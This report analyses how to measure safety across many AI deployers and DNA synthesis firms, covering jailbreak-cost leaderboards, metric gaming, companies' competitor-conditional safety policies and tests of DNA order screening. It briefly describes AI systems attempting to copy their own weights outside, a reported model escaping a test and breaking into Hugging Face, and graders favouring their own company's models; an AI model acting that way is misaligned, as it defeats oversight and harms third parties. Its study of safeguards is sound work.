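In the nonprofit FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked four companies' models and estimated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

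For a user who can reach all four models, the lowest cost is $58. If xAI fixed Grok, it would rise to $278, and if Google then fixed Gemini, it would rise above $14,000. Further improvements to Claude or GPT would not change the lowest cost until both Grok and Gemini were fixed. The cost also depends on what the user wants, since the estimate for Grok was only $24 for cyberattacks.

These figures are more useful for comparison than as estimates of what an attacker would pay. They assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, and FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were correct or how much they would help someone cause harm. The figures therefore cover the cost of getting a model to cooperate, which is only part of the cost of getting a harmful result.

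The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses expert time similarly. In tests described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. AISI expects a novice to take far longer. It also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information the model provides may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

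The result can depend heavily on who does the testing. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop one for cyberattacks. OpenAI updated the safeguards after AISI's attack, so the two teams may have tested different versions. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. An estimate of the least effort an attack requires should therefore specify the attacker's skills and tools and the deployers he can reach.

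### Which measure suits which harm?

For rare, deliberate attacks, the most relevant measure is the least effort a specified attacker would need to get the help they want from any deployer. Terrorists don't choose chatbots in proportion to usage, so the 98% average is little use for assessing the risk from them. The strength of the weakest deployer's safeguards can be a rough substitute if that deployer's AI has the capability the attackers need.

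To estimate risk from the least cost, an assessor also needs to know how many people would try and how much damage they could do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, and separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm AI adds. It cites laws in California and New York that require companies to reduce risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

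An assessor has to calculate expected harm for the whole set of companies at once, as $R(S)-R(\text{none})$, because adding up the companies' individual risks can give the wrong total. Suppose two unprotected models are equally useful to attackers, and their availability causes ten expected deaths a year. Each company's marginal risk is zero, because attackers could use the other company's model. Comparing each company with a world without AI would instead attribute all ten deaths to each, for a total of twenty.

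For mass exposure of ordinary users, such as bad medical advice, the usage-weighted failure rate is the right starting point. Suppose the block rates in the example apply to dangerous medical advice instead of attacks. If $N$ conversations could produce it, the number that do is

$$N\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(1-b_i)$$

Out of a million such conversations, 19,800 produce dangerous advice. The tenth deployer has a small share of usage but accounts for 10,000 of these cases, and the other nine account for 9,800. Raising the nine to 99.9% would prevent 8,820 cases, nearly as many as the 9,800 prevented by raising the tenth to 99%. An assessor who looked only at the least safe deployer would miss the improvement in the other nine. Where people depend on a second opinion, the assessor should also report the rate at which all the systems fail the same person, separately for different groups of people.

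Serious incidents that need no malicious user can add up across companies in another way. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a developer's risk tolerance as a budget that it can divide among capabilities. In a fictional example, the developer aims to keep a risk of large economic damage below 1% a year. If ten firms each accept a 1% yearly chance of a serious incident, the chance of at least one in a year is the same as for the ten independent models in the earlier example:

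$$1-(1-0.01)^{10}=9.6\%$$

Over ten years it is 63%. To keep the joint chance at 1% a year, each firm would have to stay at about 0.1%.

For loss of control of an AI system, the same formula may overestimate the risk. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls it naive because developers can react to a failed attempt. If they catch one system trying to copy its parameters to an outside computer, they will probably watch similar systems more closely or shut them down. The risk is then the chance that at least one system makes a competent attempt, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developers catch one.

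Suppose ten AI systems would each make an attempt, one after another. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and a failed attempt alerts the developer. If all ten attempts go ahead independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If the developer shuts down all ten systems after the first failure, the chance is only 10%. But if the systems belong to ten companies, the company that catches the first attempt has to warn the others, and they all have to act before the next attempt. If each company reacts only to attempts by its own system, or all the attempts happen at once, the chance is 65% again. An assessor should therefore check how quickly companies share warnings and act on them, as well as how good each company's safeguards are.

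### How could a firm or regulator game each measure?

The share of deployers that pass depends on who counts as a deployer. If ten resellers start offering one of the well-protected models, the share rises from nine in ten to nineteen in twenty, but the deployer that fails is as easy to misuse as before. A regulator could also lower the pass mark to 50% and report that everyone passes. The share also doesn't distinguish a deployer that blocks 94% of harmful attempts from one that blocks none.

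Weighting deployers by usage requires usage data, and nobody has complete data for models that people run on their own computers, so a regulator might leave those models out. A deployer's share of general usage can also differ from its share of misuse. If half of all harmful attempts went to the tenth deployer, the ten together would block 74.5% of them, far below the 98% average.

Any measure based on block rates depends on the test requests. Suppose the tenth deployer blocks 50 of 100 carefully written requests. If it persuades the tester to add 900 crude ones that it always blocks, its rate rises to 95%. It could also reach 100% by refusing everything, which would go unnoticed unless the tester also counted how many harmless requests it refuses.

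The choice of grader can also matter. Kim and colleagues had language models mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. Kim and colleagues didn't test the grading of harmful answers, but a company that can choose its own grader might gain a similar advantage.

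The quickest way to raise the minimum is to remove the deployer with the lowest block rate from the list. The group's score then rises from 50% to 99%, even if that deployer's website is still running. A regulator can also blame the wrong deployer, because the one with the lowest block rate may have a model too weak to help anyone, or may have been unlucky in a small test. And since the minimum depends on only one deployer, the other nine could all cut their block rates to 51% without affecting it.

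The chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises with the number of deployers. With a hundred independent deployers that each block 99% of attempts, that chance is 63%, so a regulator could make the market look safer by counting fewer deployers. An industry group could get a low figure by assuming that failures always coincide. For ten deployers that each block 99% of attempts, that assumption gives 1%, instead of the 9.6% expected if failures are independent.

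A company can raise its measured cost of attack by blocking the attacks a tester has published, even if close variants still work. FAR.AI withheld some attacks. The measure also doesn't show how many people would be willing to pay a high cost.

Measures of risk that rely on companies' own estimates have a similar problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that thresholds give companies a stronger incentive to report low risks, and suggests that regulators may need to make their own estimates. If ten firms each reported a 1% yearly chance of a serious incident when the true figure was 3%, the chance of at least one incident would be 26%, not the 9.6% implied by their reports.

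A regulator could make much of this gaming easier to spot by publishing the list of deployers, their usage shares and the failure matrix, with the harmful requests replaced by code numbers. Others could then recalculate the averages, the weakest link and the rate of joint failure. Estimating the least cost would still require attacking the deployers as a group.

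## If one deployer is weak, do the others' safeguards still matter?

Under the weakest-link measure, nine well-protected deployers could cut their safeguards almost to the level of a weaker tenth without changing the group's score. Several AI companies accept a milder version of this reasoning in their safety policies, where some of the protection they promise depends on what their competitors do.

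The policies rely on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a set of deployers $S$, written $R(S)$ earlier. A company's marginal risk is the part of this harm that would disappear without its product, or $R(S)-R(S\setminus i)$ for company $i$. In their brief on competitors' models, Williams and colleagues call marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because catastrophes are so rare that absolute risk is hard to estimate.

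But a company that wants to weaken its safeguards needs a different figure, the amount by which the total would rise:

$$\Delta R=R(S_{\text{weakened}})-R(S_{\text{current}})$$

A low marginal risk today doesn't settle this, because it may be low only because the safeguards work.

### What have the companies promised?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, gives two sets of safeguards for each dangerous capability. Anthropic plans to implement the first set regardless of what other companies do. The second set is what it thinks the whole industry would have to implement to keep catastrophic risks low, and Anthropic says it can't commit to doing so unilaterally.

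Anthropic's promises for itself and its recommendations for the industry are nearly the same for AI that could help someone with a basic science education make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers that guard against misuse, and it expects to meet the industry standard as well. The promises and recommendations differ for AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, but it recommends that the industry protect models well enough that even well-funded teams are unlikely to jailbreak or steal them. That would probably require RAND SL4, a security standard meant to stop states from stealing a model.

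Earlier versions of the policy presented some of these recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors didn't match it. It now starts from a lower level and will add protection if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It has not lowered any safeguard already in place.

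Anthropic argues that a careful company that paused alone might fall behind, and then "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a "marginal risk and ecosystem analysis" if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small. The analysis must explain how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits Anthropic expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve risk reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a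 separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

These obstacles make the argument hard to use casually, but Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role.

Appendix A of the policy adds three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary. The third commitment applies to any model: if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match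 at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The requirement about all competitors works like a weakest-link rule. If nine developers can show they have contained the risk and a tenth can't, the commitment doesn't oblige Anthropic to match the nine. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could wait for evidence from the others. All of them might then end up well protected, or none of them, depending on whether someone was willing to go first. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

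The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then meet the conditions described earlier, including staying more protective than the other developer. If that developer has no safeguards, almost anything would be more protective, so the limit on OpenAI's reductions depends largely on the condition that the overall risk of severe harm must not meaningfully increase.

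Under another provision, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' dangerous models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. The group uses public evidence about how those companies protect their models. The provision doesn't require rigorous confirmation or a public announcement, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence a release without anyone outside OpenAI knowing.

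OpenAI may soon change these rules. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the old one in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, likewise describes some safeguards as having much less social value unless all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It also allows the company to reduce security around a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

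The argument is most convincing for security against theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing Google's. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit this comparison with open models for security against theft, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code permits it for other safeguards.

Other industries rarely accept a competitor's poor safety as a reason to weaken one's own. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. European transport rules do use a comparative standard, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones, so an unsafe competitor doesn't lower the standard.

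### When would weaker safeguards make no difference?

To justify weaker safeguards against misuse, a company has to show that a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker protection, that malicious users know about it and can easily switch to it, and that they gain nothing by using both models together.

Suppose 100 people try to misuse a well-protected chatbot, and its safeguards stop 99 of them. An equally capable model without safeguards is also available. If a share $k$ of the people who are stopped know about this model, and a share $s$ of those can switch to it, the safeguards prevent

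$$99\,(1-ks)$$

people from getting help. If 70% know about the other model and 80% of those can switch, that is about 44 people. If both shares are 95%, it is about 10. The safeguards become worthless only if everyone knows about the alternative and everyone can use it.

Williams and colleagues rate the assumptions about awareness and switching as "questionable". Besides the reasons above, they point out that the competitor's dangerous capabilities may not be public. A malicious user who has never heard of the competitor's model may learn what AI can do for him only when a famous chatbot stops refusing his requests.

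The shares also vary between users. An intelligence agency probably knows every important model and can run any of them, so its $ks$ is close to 1 and one company's refusals do very little to stop it. The same refusals may be enough to stop a teenager who has only ever used one chatbot. An assessor who uses one average for both will overstate the protection against the agency and understate it against the teenager.

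Williams and colleagues think that using two models together probably gives some extra help. This is consistent with tests by Jones and colleagues, where some pairs of models did far better together than either did alone. A company's model may be no stronger overall than a competitor's but still be better at one difficult step, and weaker safeguards on that model would make its help with that step available.

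None of this applies to accidents such as bad medical advice, where a company's weaker safeguards expose its own users whatever its competitors do.

### Can a company check its competitors?

Even if the argument is sound, a company needs facts about its competitors to apply it, and Williams and colleagues describe two mistakes it could make. It could overestimate a competitor's capabilities because it trusts an exaggerated press release or a benchmark that isn't comparable. Or it could underestimate the competitor's safeguards, because a model's behaviour doesn't reveal all of them and different techniques can achieve the same result. Either mistake would lead the company to conclude that it can safely use weaker safeguards on its own model.

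Companies have trouble judging even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having established that the model needed them. In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't using its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that can misjudge a model it built and tested is unlikely to be very accurate about one it can only use through a competitor's website.

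Companies can reduce these errors by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. A common measure of capability would also help. OpenAI has proposed combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026). Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published.

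The company must then estimate $\Delta R$, the rise in total risk, and decide whether it is acceptable. OpenAI's condition is that the rise isn't "meaningful", and Anthropic's old clause described its own contribution as "small". Neither company gave a number. Williams and colleagues suspect that competitive pressure would lead companies to underestimate the rise.

### How can standards fall?

Standards can fall suddenly if one company abandons its safeguards and the others follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. In the previous section's example of ten deployers, suppose the nine that block 99% of harmful attempts start blocking only 55%. The tenth is still the weakest, at 50%, but if harmful attempts are distributed in proportion to usage, the share that the group blocks falls from 98% to 55%. OpenAI's rule would prevent this only if someone correctly judged that the overall risk had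 risen.

They can also fall gradually, through the "boiling frog" effect described earlier. This can happen even within a single company. If its policy permits any release that adds only a little risk, it can divide one large change into five small ones and approve each of them. A limit on the risk each release adds therefore needs a second limit on the total added over a period such as a year.

A company that lowers its safeguards may also have trouble in court, because it could hardly claim that a risk it had once guarded against was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues consider this a real danger, although they haven't done a full legal analysis. They also expect weaker safeguards could damage public trust, especially if a visible accident followed.

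### Risk compared with what?

How much risk a model seems to add depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two common baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

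Suppose an attack would succeed 1% of the time with 2023 technology, and five companies in turn release models that each raise that chance by one percentage point. Regulators allow an increase of no more than two points. If they use a post-AI baseline, which includes the models already released, all five models pass even though the chance of success rises to 6%. If they use a pre-AI baseline, the third model exceeds the limit because it brings the total increase to three points.

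Anthropic's policy uses both kinds of comparison. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace an expert whom a team would otherwise need, and a footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Its marginal risk analysis compares Anthropic with present competitors. A model could therefore cross the threshold while adding little marginal risk. Anthropic would at least have to report both facts, because it promises to assess the remaining absolute risk and to acknowledge it if it is significant, even where Anthropic's own contribution is small.

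Meta's February 2025 framework treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, since attackers could use the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

To judge whether its own safeguard still protects anyone, a company needs to know what else is available now, which a pre-AI baseline leaves out. An assessor of the whole group does need the pre-AI baseline, because the group has no competitors to compare it with. The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

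### The companies' reply

The companies can reply that they would often break an unconditional promise. According to Williams and Freund, if Anthropic had been unable to put adequate safeguards in place under its old policy, it could have paused and fallen behind, or invoked the clause that excused it when competitors were less careful. The clause would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution was small even if it wasn't. They also report Anthropic's concern that the old rules discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the admission would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, but on balance they prefer it.

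Some safeguards require a lot of computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring increases the computing power OpenAI needs by about 20%. OpenAI now requires this monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning. A competitor that skips the monitoring could use that computing power to train its next model.

The companies propose a common standard as the remedy. In People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI's leaders call for standards under which developers that put safety first wouldn't lose out to their competitors. Anthropic would like third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the relevant developers. Williams and Freund reply that, by its own logic, Anthropic must campaign harder for regulation. They also warn that other companies may copy Anthropic's weaker promises but not its new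 reports, which still rely largely on the company's account of itself.

Companies sometimes accept the burden of safety measures that their competitors may not adopt. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom reports that OpenAI later described the pause as a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. In DNA synthesis, a group of leading companies has voluntarily screened orders for more than a decade, while some competitors have not.

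The companies' reply is a reasonable argument against expecting one of them to stop developing AI for years while the others continue, but a much weaker argument for removing a filter that already exists and costs little to run. Anthropic's current policy fits this distinction, because its promise to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons doesn't depend on what competitors do.

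### How much does partial coverage buy?

An assessor of the whole group also needs to know how the risk changes as more deployers adopt safeguards. The same question arises in DNA synthesis, where an attacker needs to find only one company that will fill a dangerous order. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues that DNA synthesis companies can be reasonably safe as a group before all of them screen their orders.

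The essay models one attacker who tries to order DNA. The police, or his own fear of being caught, may stop him before he places an order. Otherwise, he gets the DNA if he identifies a company that doesn't screen, chooses such a company by chance, or orders from a company whose screening fails. A company that catches the order may report him, but he can try again if he is still free and not discouraged.

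IFP describes these steps in an appendix and offers the model itself on request. A simplified version shows how they fit together. Let $c$ be the share of companies that screen, $e$ the share of dangerous orders that screening catches, and $g$ the chance that the attacker can identify a company that doesn't screen. If he can't identify one, he picks at random. His chance of success on each attempt is then

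$$q=g+(1-g)(1-ce)$$

Let $d$ be the chance that something stops him before his first order, and $r$ the chance that he tries again after a failure. His overall chance of getting the DNA is

$$P=(1-d)\,\frac{q}{1-r(1-q)}$$

The table assumes that nothing stops him beforehand ($d=0$), that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, and that half of all failures make him give up or get him arrested ($r=0.5$). These values are illustrative and don't come from IFP.

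| Companies that screen | Attacker succeeds if he can't tell who screens | Attacker succeeds if he can identify a non-screener nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | over 99% |
| 20% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 71% | 98% |
| 60% | 63% | 97% |
| 80% | 44% | 96% |
| 90% | 32% | 96% |

If an attacker can't tell which companies screen, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% reduces his chance of success by 5 percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 90% reduces it by 12. The first reduction is smaller because, when few companies screen, an attacker who encounters one that does will probably reach one that doesn't on his next attempt.

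IFP's own model, which also varies deterrence and the chance of arrest, shows a sharper version of this pattern. Raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% makes no meaningful difference, but protection improves rapidly once coverage passes 50–60%. IFP proposes a target of more than 80% of companies, though it notes that 80% is not a sharp threshold. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, so at 80% coverage about 40 would still fill orders without screening.

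The essay's writers work at Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening projects, and they want governments to make screening compulsory. That is no reason to reject the model, but its figures depend on how attackers respond to the chance of being caught, and nobody has observed many people trying to buy DNA for a weapon. The overall pattern in the model's results therefore seems more reliable than the 80% figure.

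The right-hand column shows that raising coverage from 20% to 90% hardly helps if the attacker can usually identify a company that doesn't screen. IFP therefore opposes public lists of the companies that screen, since they would show an attacker which ones to avoid. It prefers national laws, because an attacker then has to assume that any company in the country might screen.

#### Stolen cars

IFP cites car theft as evidence that hidden protection can work even when only some targets have it. In the 1980s and 1990s, some American drivers began to fit LoJack, a concealed radio transmitter that let the police find a stolen car. Thieves couldn't see which cars had one. IFP reports that thefts fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars carried it.

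That result doesn't fit well with IFP's claim that screening a small share of DNA orders achieves almost nothing. A likely explanation is that car thieves steal many cars. If 2% of cars have a transmitter, someone who steals 100 cars at random has an 87% chance of taking at least one that does, and the signal may lead the police to the thief's whole operation. If 2% of DNA orders were screened, someone who needed only one order would face a 2% chance of being screened.

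The fall in thefts also doesn't show how many thieves moved to cities without LoJack or took up other crimes. IFP gives no figure for either. If half of the thefts prevented in the city had happened elsewhere instead, the benefit to the country would have been half the benefit to the city. An assessor of AI deployers has the same problem, because a fall in misuse at the protected deployers could mean that people gave up or went elsewhere. To tell which, the assessor would also need to count misuse at the unprotected deployers.

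### Where does the model fail for AI?

If failure has no consequences for the attacker, he always tries again ($r=1$), and $P$ equals $1-d$ at any level of coverage, as long as some attempts can succeed. Beyond the first deterrent, partial coverage therefore helps only because a failed attempt might stop him.

Trying to buy DNA costs money and reveals the customer's name and what he wanted. Asking a chatbot may take a few seconds. A user who is refused can open another company's website, and unless the first company notices him and acts, he has lost almost nothing. He can also learn whether a chatbot refuses just by asking, so $g$ can be close to 1 even if nobody publishes a list of weak deployers. Publishing one would shorten his search, and whether assessors should name weak deployers is a question for later.

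A criminal can tell when a chatbot refuses his request, but he doesn't know whether the company is monitoring his account and might report him. A website that answers a harmful question could still lead the police to him, much as an unlocked car could contain a hidden tracker such as LoJack. This may deter fraudsters in particular because, like car thieves, they have to repeat their crime many times. If 20% of websites secretly monitored for fraud and reliably reported it, a fraudster who used ten websites chosen at random would have an 89% chance of using at least one that monitored.

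An open-weight model removes this protection, because the user can download it and run it on his own computer, where he can be sure that no company is watching. If the model is also famous, he doesn't have to search for it. Coverage then has almost no effect on someone who can run it, even if 99% of deployers have excellent safeguards. This weakness is also harder to fix than a DNA company's. A DNA company can start screening its orders next month, but a developer that improves its open-weight model can't recall the copies people already have.

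For such users, the other deployers' safeguards matter only if those deployers' models are more capable than the open-weight one. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time without AI, 4% with the best open-weight model, and 10% with the best protected model. If the safeguards hold, they keep the chance of success at 4% instead of 10%. If the attacker can also ask the protected models harmless-looking questions and use the answers to improve the open-weight model, he might close part of that gap. In the chemistry tests by Kaunismaa and colleagues, this kind of help closed about 40% of the gap. The same share here would raise his chance to 6.4%, and the safeguards would still prevent the remaining 3.6-point increase.

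Once an open-weight model reaches 10% by itself, those 3.6 points disappear. Until then, the safeguards provide time to prepare other defences, such as screening DNA orders or repairing software. How much time depends on how quickly open models catch up, so an assessor has to remeasure the gap whenever an important open model appears.

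## How have DNA synthesis companies been tested as a group?

A laboratory that needs a gene can send the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU, according to IFP. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes two checks that a careful company makes. Sequence screening looks for DNA that belongs to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Customer screening verifies who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate scientific purpose. If screening flags an order, staff investigate the customer before deciding whether to fill it.

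In most countries these checks are still voluntary. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* how a *Guardian* reporter embarrassed the industry in 2006 by ordering a short piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London under an invented company name. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper check with no human review. Critics thought it less effective than many companies' existing checks, and the two manufacturers had withdrawn it by September. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common screening protocol.

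The consortium has no power over companies that don't join. Jason Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible companies accept the cost and delay of screening and may lose orders to companies that skip it.

### The 1918 influenza orders

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 DNA synthesis companies as a group by trying to buy DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. According to the University of Nebraska's medical centre, their finding describes screening practices in October 2023.

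Kevin Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that his team had the FBI's approval, in testimony titled *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research and falsely claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Even so, 36 of the 38 companies shipped, together supplying enough DNA to make the virus three times over. Neither the companies nor the researchers broke any law.

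The peer-reviewed paper *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, January 2026) reports that 24 of 25 companies outside the consortium shipped influenza DNA, as did 12 of the other 13. *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2024) identifies those 13 as consortium members.

The rates are 96% and 92%, so membership made no visible difference. But the comparison is weak, because only one company in each group didn't ship and the researchers disguised the two groups' orders differently. Consortium members may be better at screening in ways this test could not detect.

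Only one of the 36 companies asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. It had noticed DNA for ricin, a poison. The researchers had also ordered this DNA from some companies and had made it easier to spot. The same company shipped the influenza DNA without comment.

The researchers then went back to eight American companies outside the consortium and ordered undisguised influenza DNA. According to their law enforcement contacts, officers would by then have spoken to every company about the first round. All eight companies shipped the DNA, and none verified the buyer's identity, asked for authorisation or reported the order.

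### Why couldn't one company judge the whole order?

US law controls DNA that someone could use to produce the virus directly, but not separate pieces of that DNA. Each company received an order for a few pieces, and none knew what the others had received. After the test, several consortium members told the researchers that they had recognised the sequences and shipped them because each piece was legal and harmless by itself. They said they could not detect an order split among several suppliers.

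This is a version of the combination problem in which the buyer divided the order so that no company would see what it was for. He didn't need to combine the companies' abilities, because any one of them could have made all the pieces.

The lack of information explains only part of the result. A piece of the 1918 virus is a warning sign even on its own, and the customer was supposedly a desk-based nonprofit. US guidance at the time advised companies that found such a sequence to contact the customer's biosafety officer, which they could do without seeing their competitors' records. Several members of the consortium also said that they couldn't ask for authorisation without losing customers to less cautious firms.

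The missing information would have to come from a shared record of orders. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2004 proposal by the biologist George Church for a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones at other companies. IFP reports that efforts to build one are still at an early stage more than twenty years later. Companies are reluctant to pool their customers' sequences because customers regard them as trade secrets. Edison and colleagues suggest that the firms selling screening software could compare orders that partly match controlled sequences, if they can do so without exposing customers' data. Such a firm may screen for many suppliers, so it could notice a pattern that no single supplier can see.

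### What does 36 out of 38 measure?

IFP says that people in the field "hotly debated" the study's methods. The most serious objection comes from the companies' own explanation, that shipping an order doesn't prove a failure to detect it. The study would count a company with excellent software as a failure if it shipped the order, just as it would a company with no software.

Edison and colleagues concede that for most of the companies they couldn't tell which had happened. They reply that they were testing whether voluntary screening keeps the material for a controlled virus away from an unauthorised buyer, and that the reason a company shipped doesn't matter for that question. This seems right, but it means the result doesn't show that 95% of companies don't screen. The reason also matters for the remedy, because better software won't help a company that already recognises the sequence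 and ships it anyway. The second round is easier to interpret because the orders weren't disguised. Any competent screening should have caught them, so a company that shipped one either lacked competent screening or ignored what its screening found.

Another objection is that buying DNA is far from having a weapon. Some biosecurity specialists have made this point about such tests since the *Guardian* story. Edison and colleagues accept that producing an infectious virus from DNA is a further, harder step. They also think the 1918 virus is unlikely to cause a pandemic today, because related modern strains give people some immunity. IFP describes a trial in which 153 novices, some with help from mid-2025 language models, spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. The models did not substantially help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, although the novices who had them did better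 on 16 of 17 individual tasks. The MIT test therefore measured only one of the several barriers that affect the risk of an attack.

The sample was also limited to companies in countries that US officials had approved. It included no Chinese suppliers, which the researchers estimate have 40% of the world market. Results from 38 companies can't establish what share of all 200 would ship, but the 36 that did are far more than enough for someone who needs only a few willing suppliers.

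### Tests with more than one kind of customer

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), which is separate from the companies' IGSC, designed a broader test. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* sets out a plan for 2024 and 2025 in which a team of biologists would invent customers with different backgrounds and design sequences with different levels of risk. The team would order the sequences through the companies' usual channels and observe the whole process, including any follow-up questions. EBRC planned to consult DNA companies, law enforcement, security agencies and biosecurity experts on what to test.

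Varying both the customer and the sequence addresses a weakness of the MIT test, which used one unconvincing customer. Suppose a company ships a dangerous sequence to a university virologist but questions the same order from a man with a rented office. Its sequence screening probably worked, and it used the customer check to decide whether to ship. A company that also questions the man about harmless DNA may be checking only customers. A test with a single customer can't distinguish these two companies.

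EBRC wanted to learn how many companies screen, so that later tests could measure progress. It also wanted to find out which companies needed help and which dangerous sequences existing software misses. It planned to use an anonymised report to brief the people concerned.

No results are public. IFP says that EBRC's study and two others, from 2023 and 2024, support the general finding that screening across the industry is inadequate, but outsiders cannot check this. The essay's writers worked with EBRC on its study, and their employer, Sentinel Bio, paid for it. The writers say the results are secret because publishing them could reveal specific weaknesses and show attackers which companies to use.

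Both are good reasons to withhold names and sequences, but much weaker reasons to withhold totals. Without naming any companies, the MIT researchers published how many had shipped, so readers could still see the scale of the problem. If EBRC published the same count for each type of customer and sequence, a later test could show whether the industry had improved.

### A definition of adequate

Most discussions of DNA screening call for more of it without specifying how much would be enough. IFP's essay of June 2026 is a rare exception. It sets four conditions for the industry to meet by 2030:

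- More than 80% of the companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory) screen both orders and customers.
- An attacker can't easily identify the companies that might let an order through.
- Legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and with little trouble.
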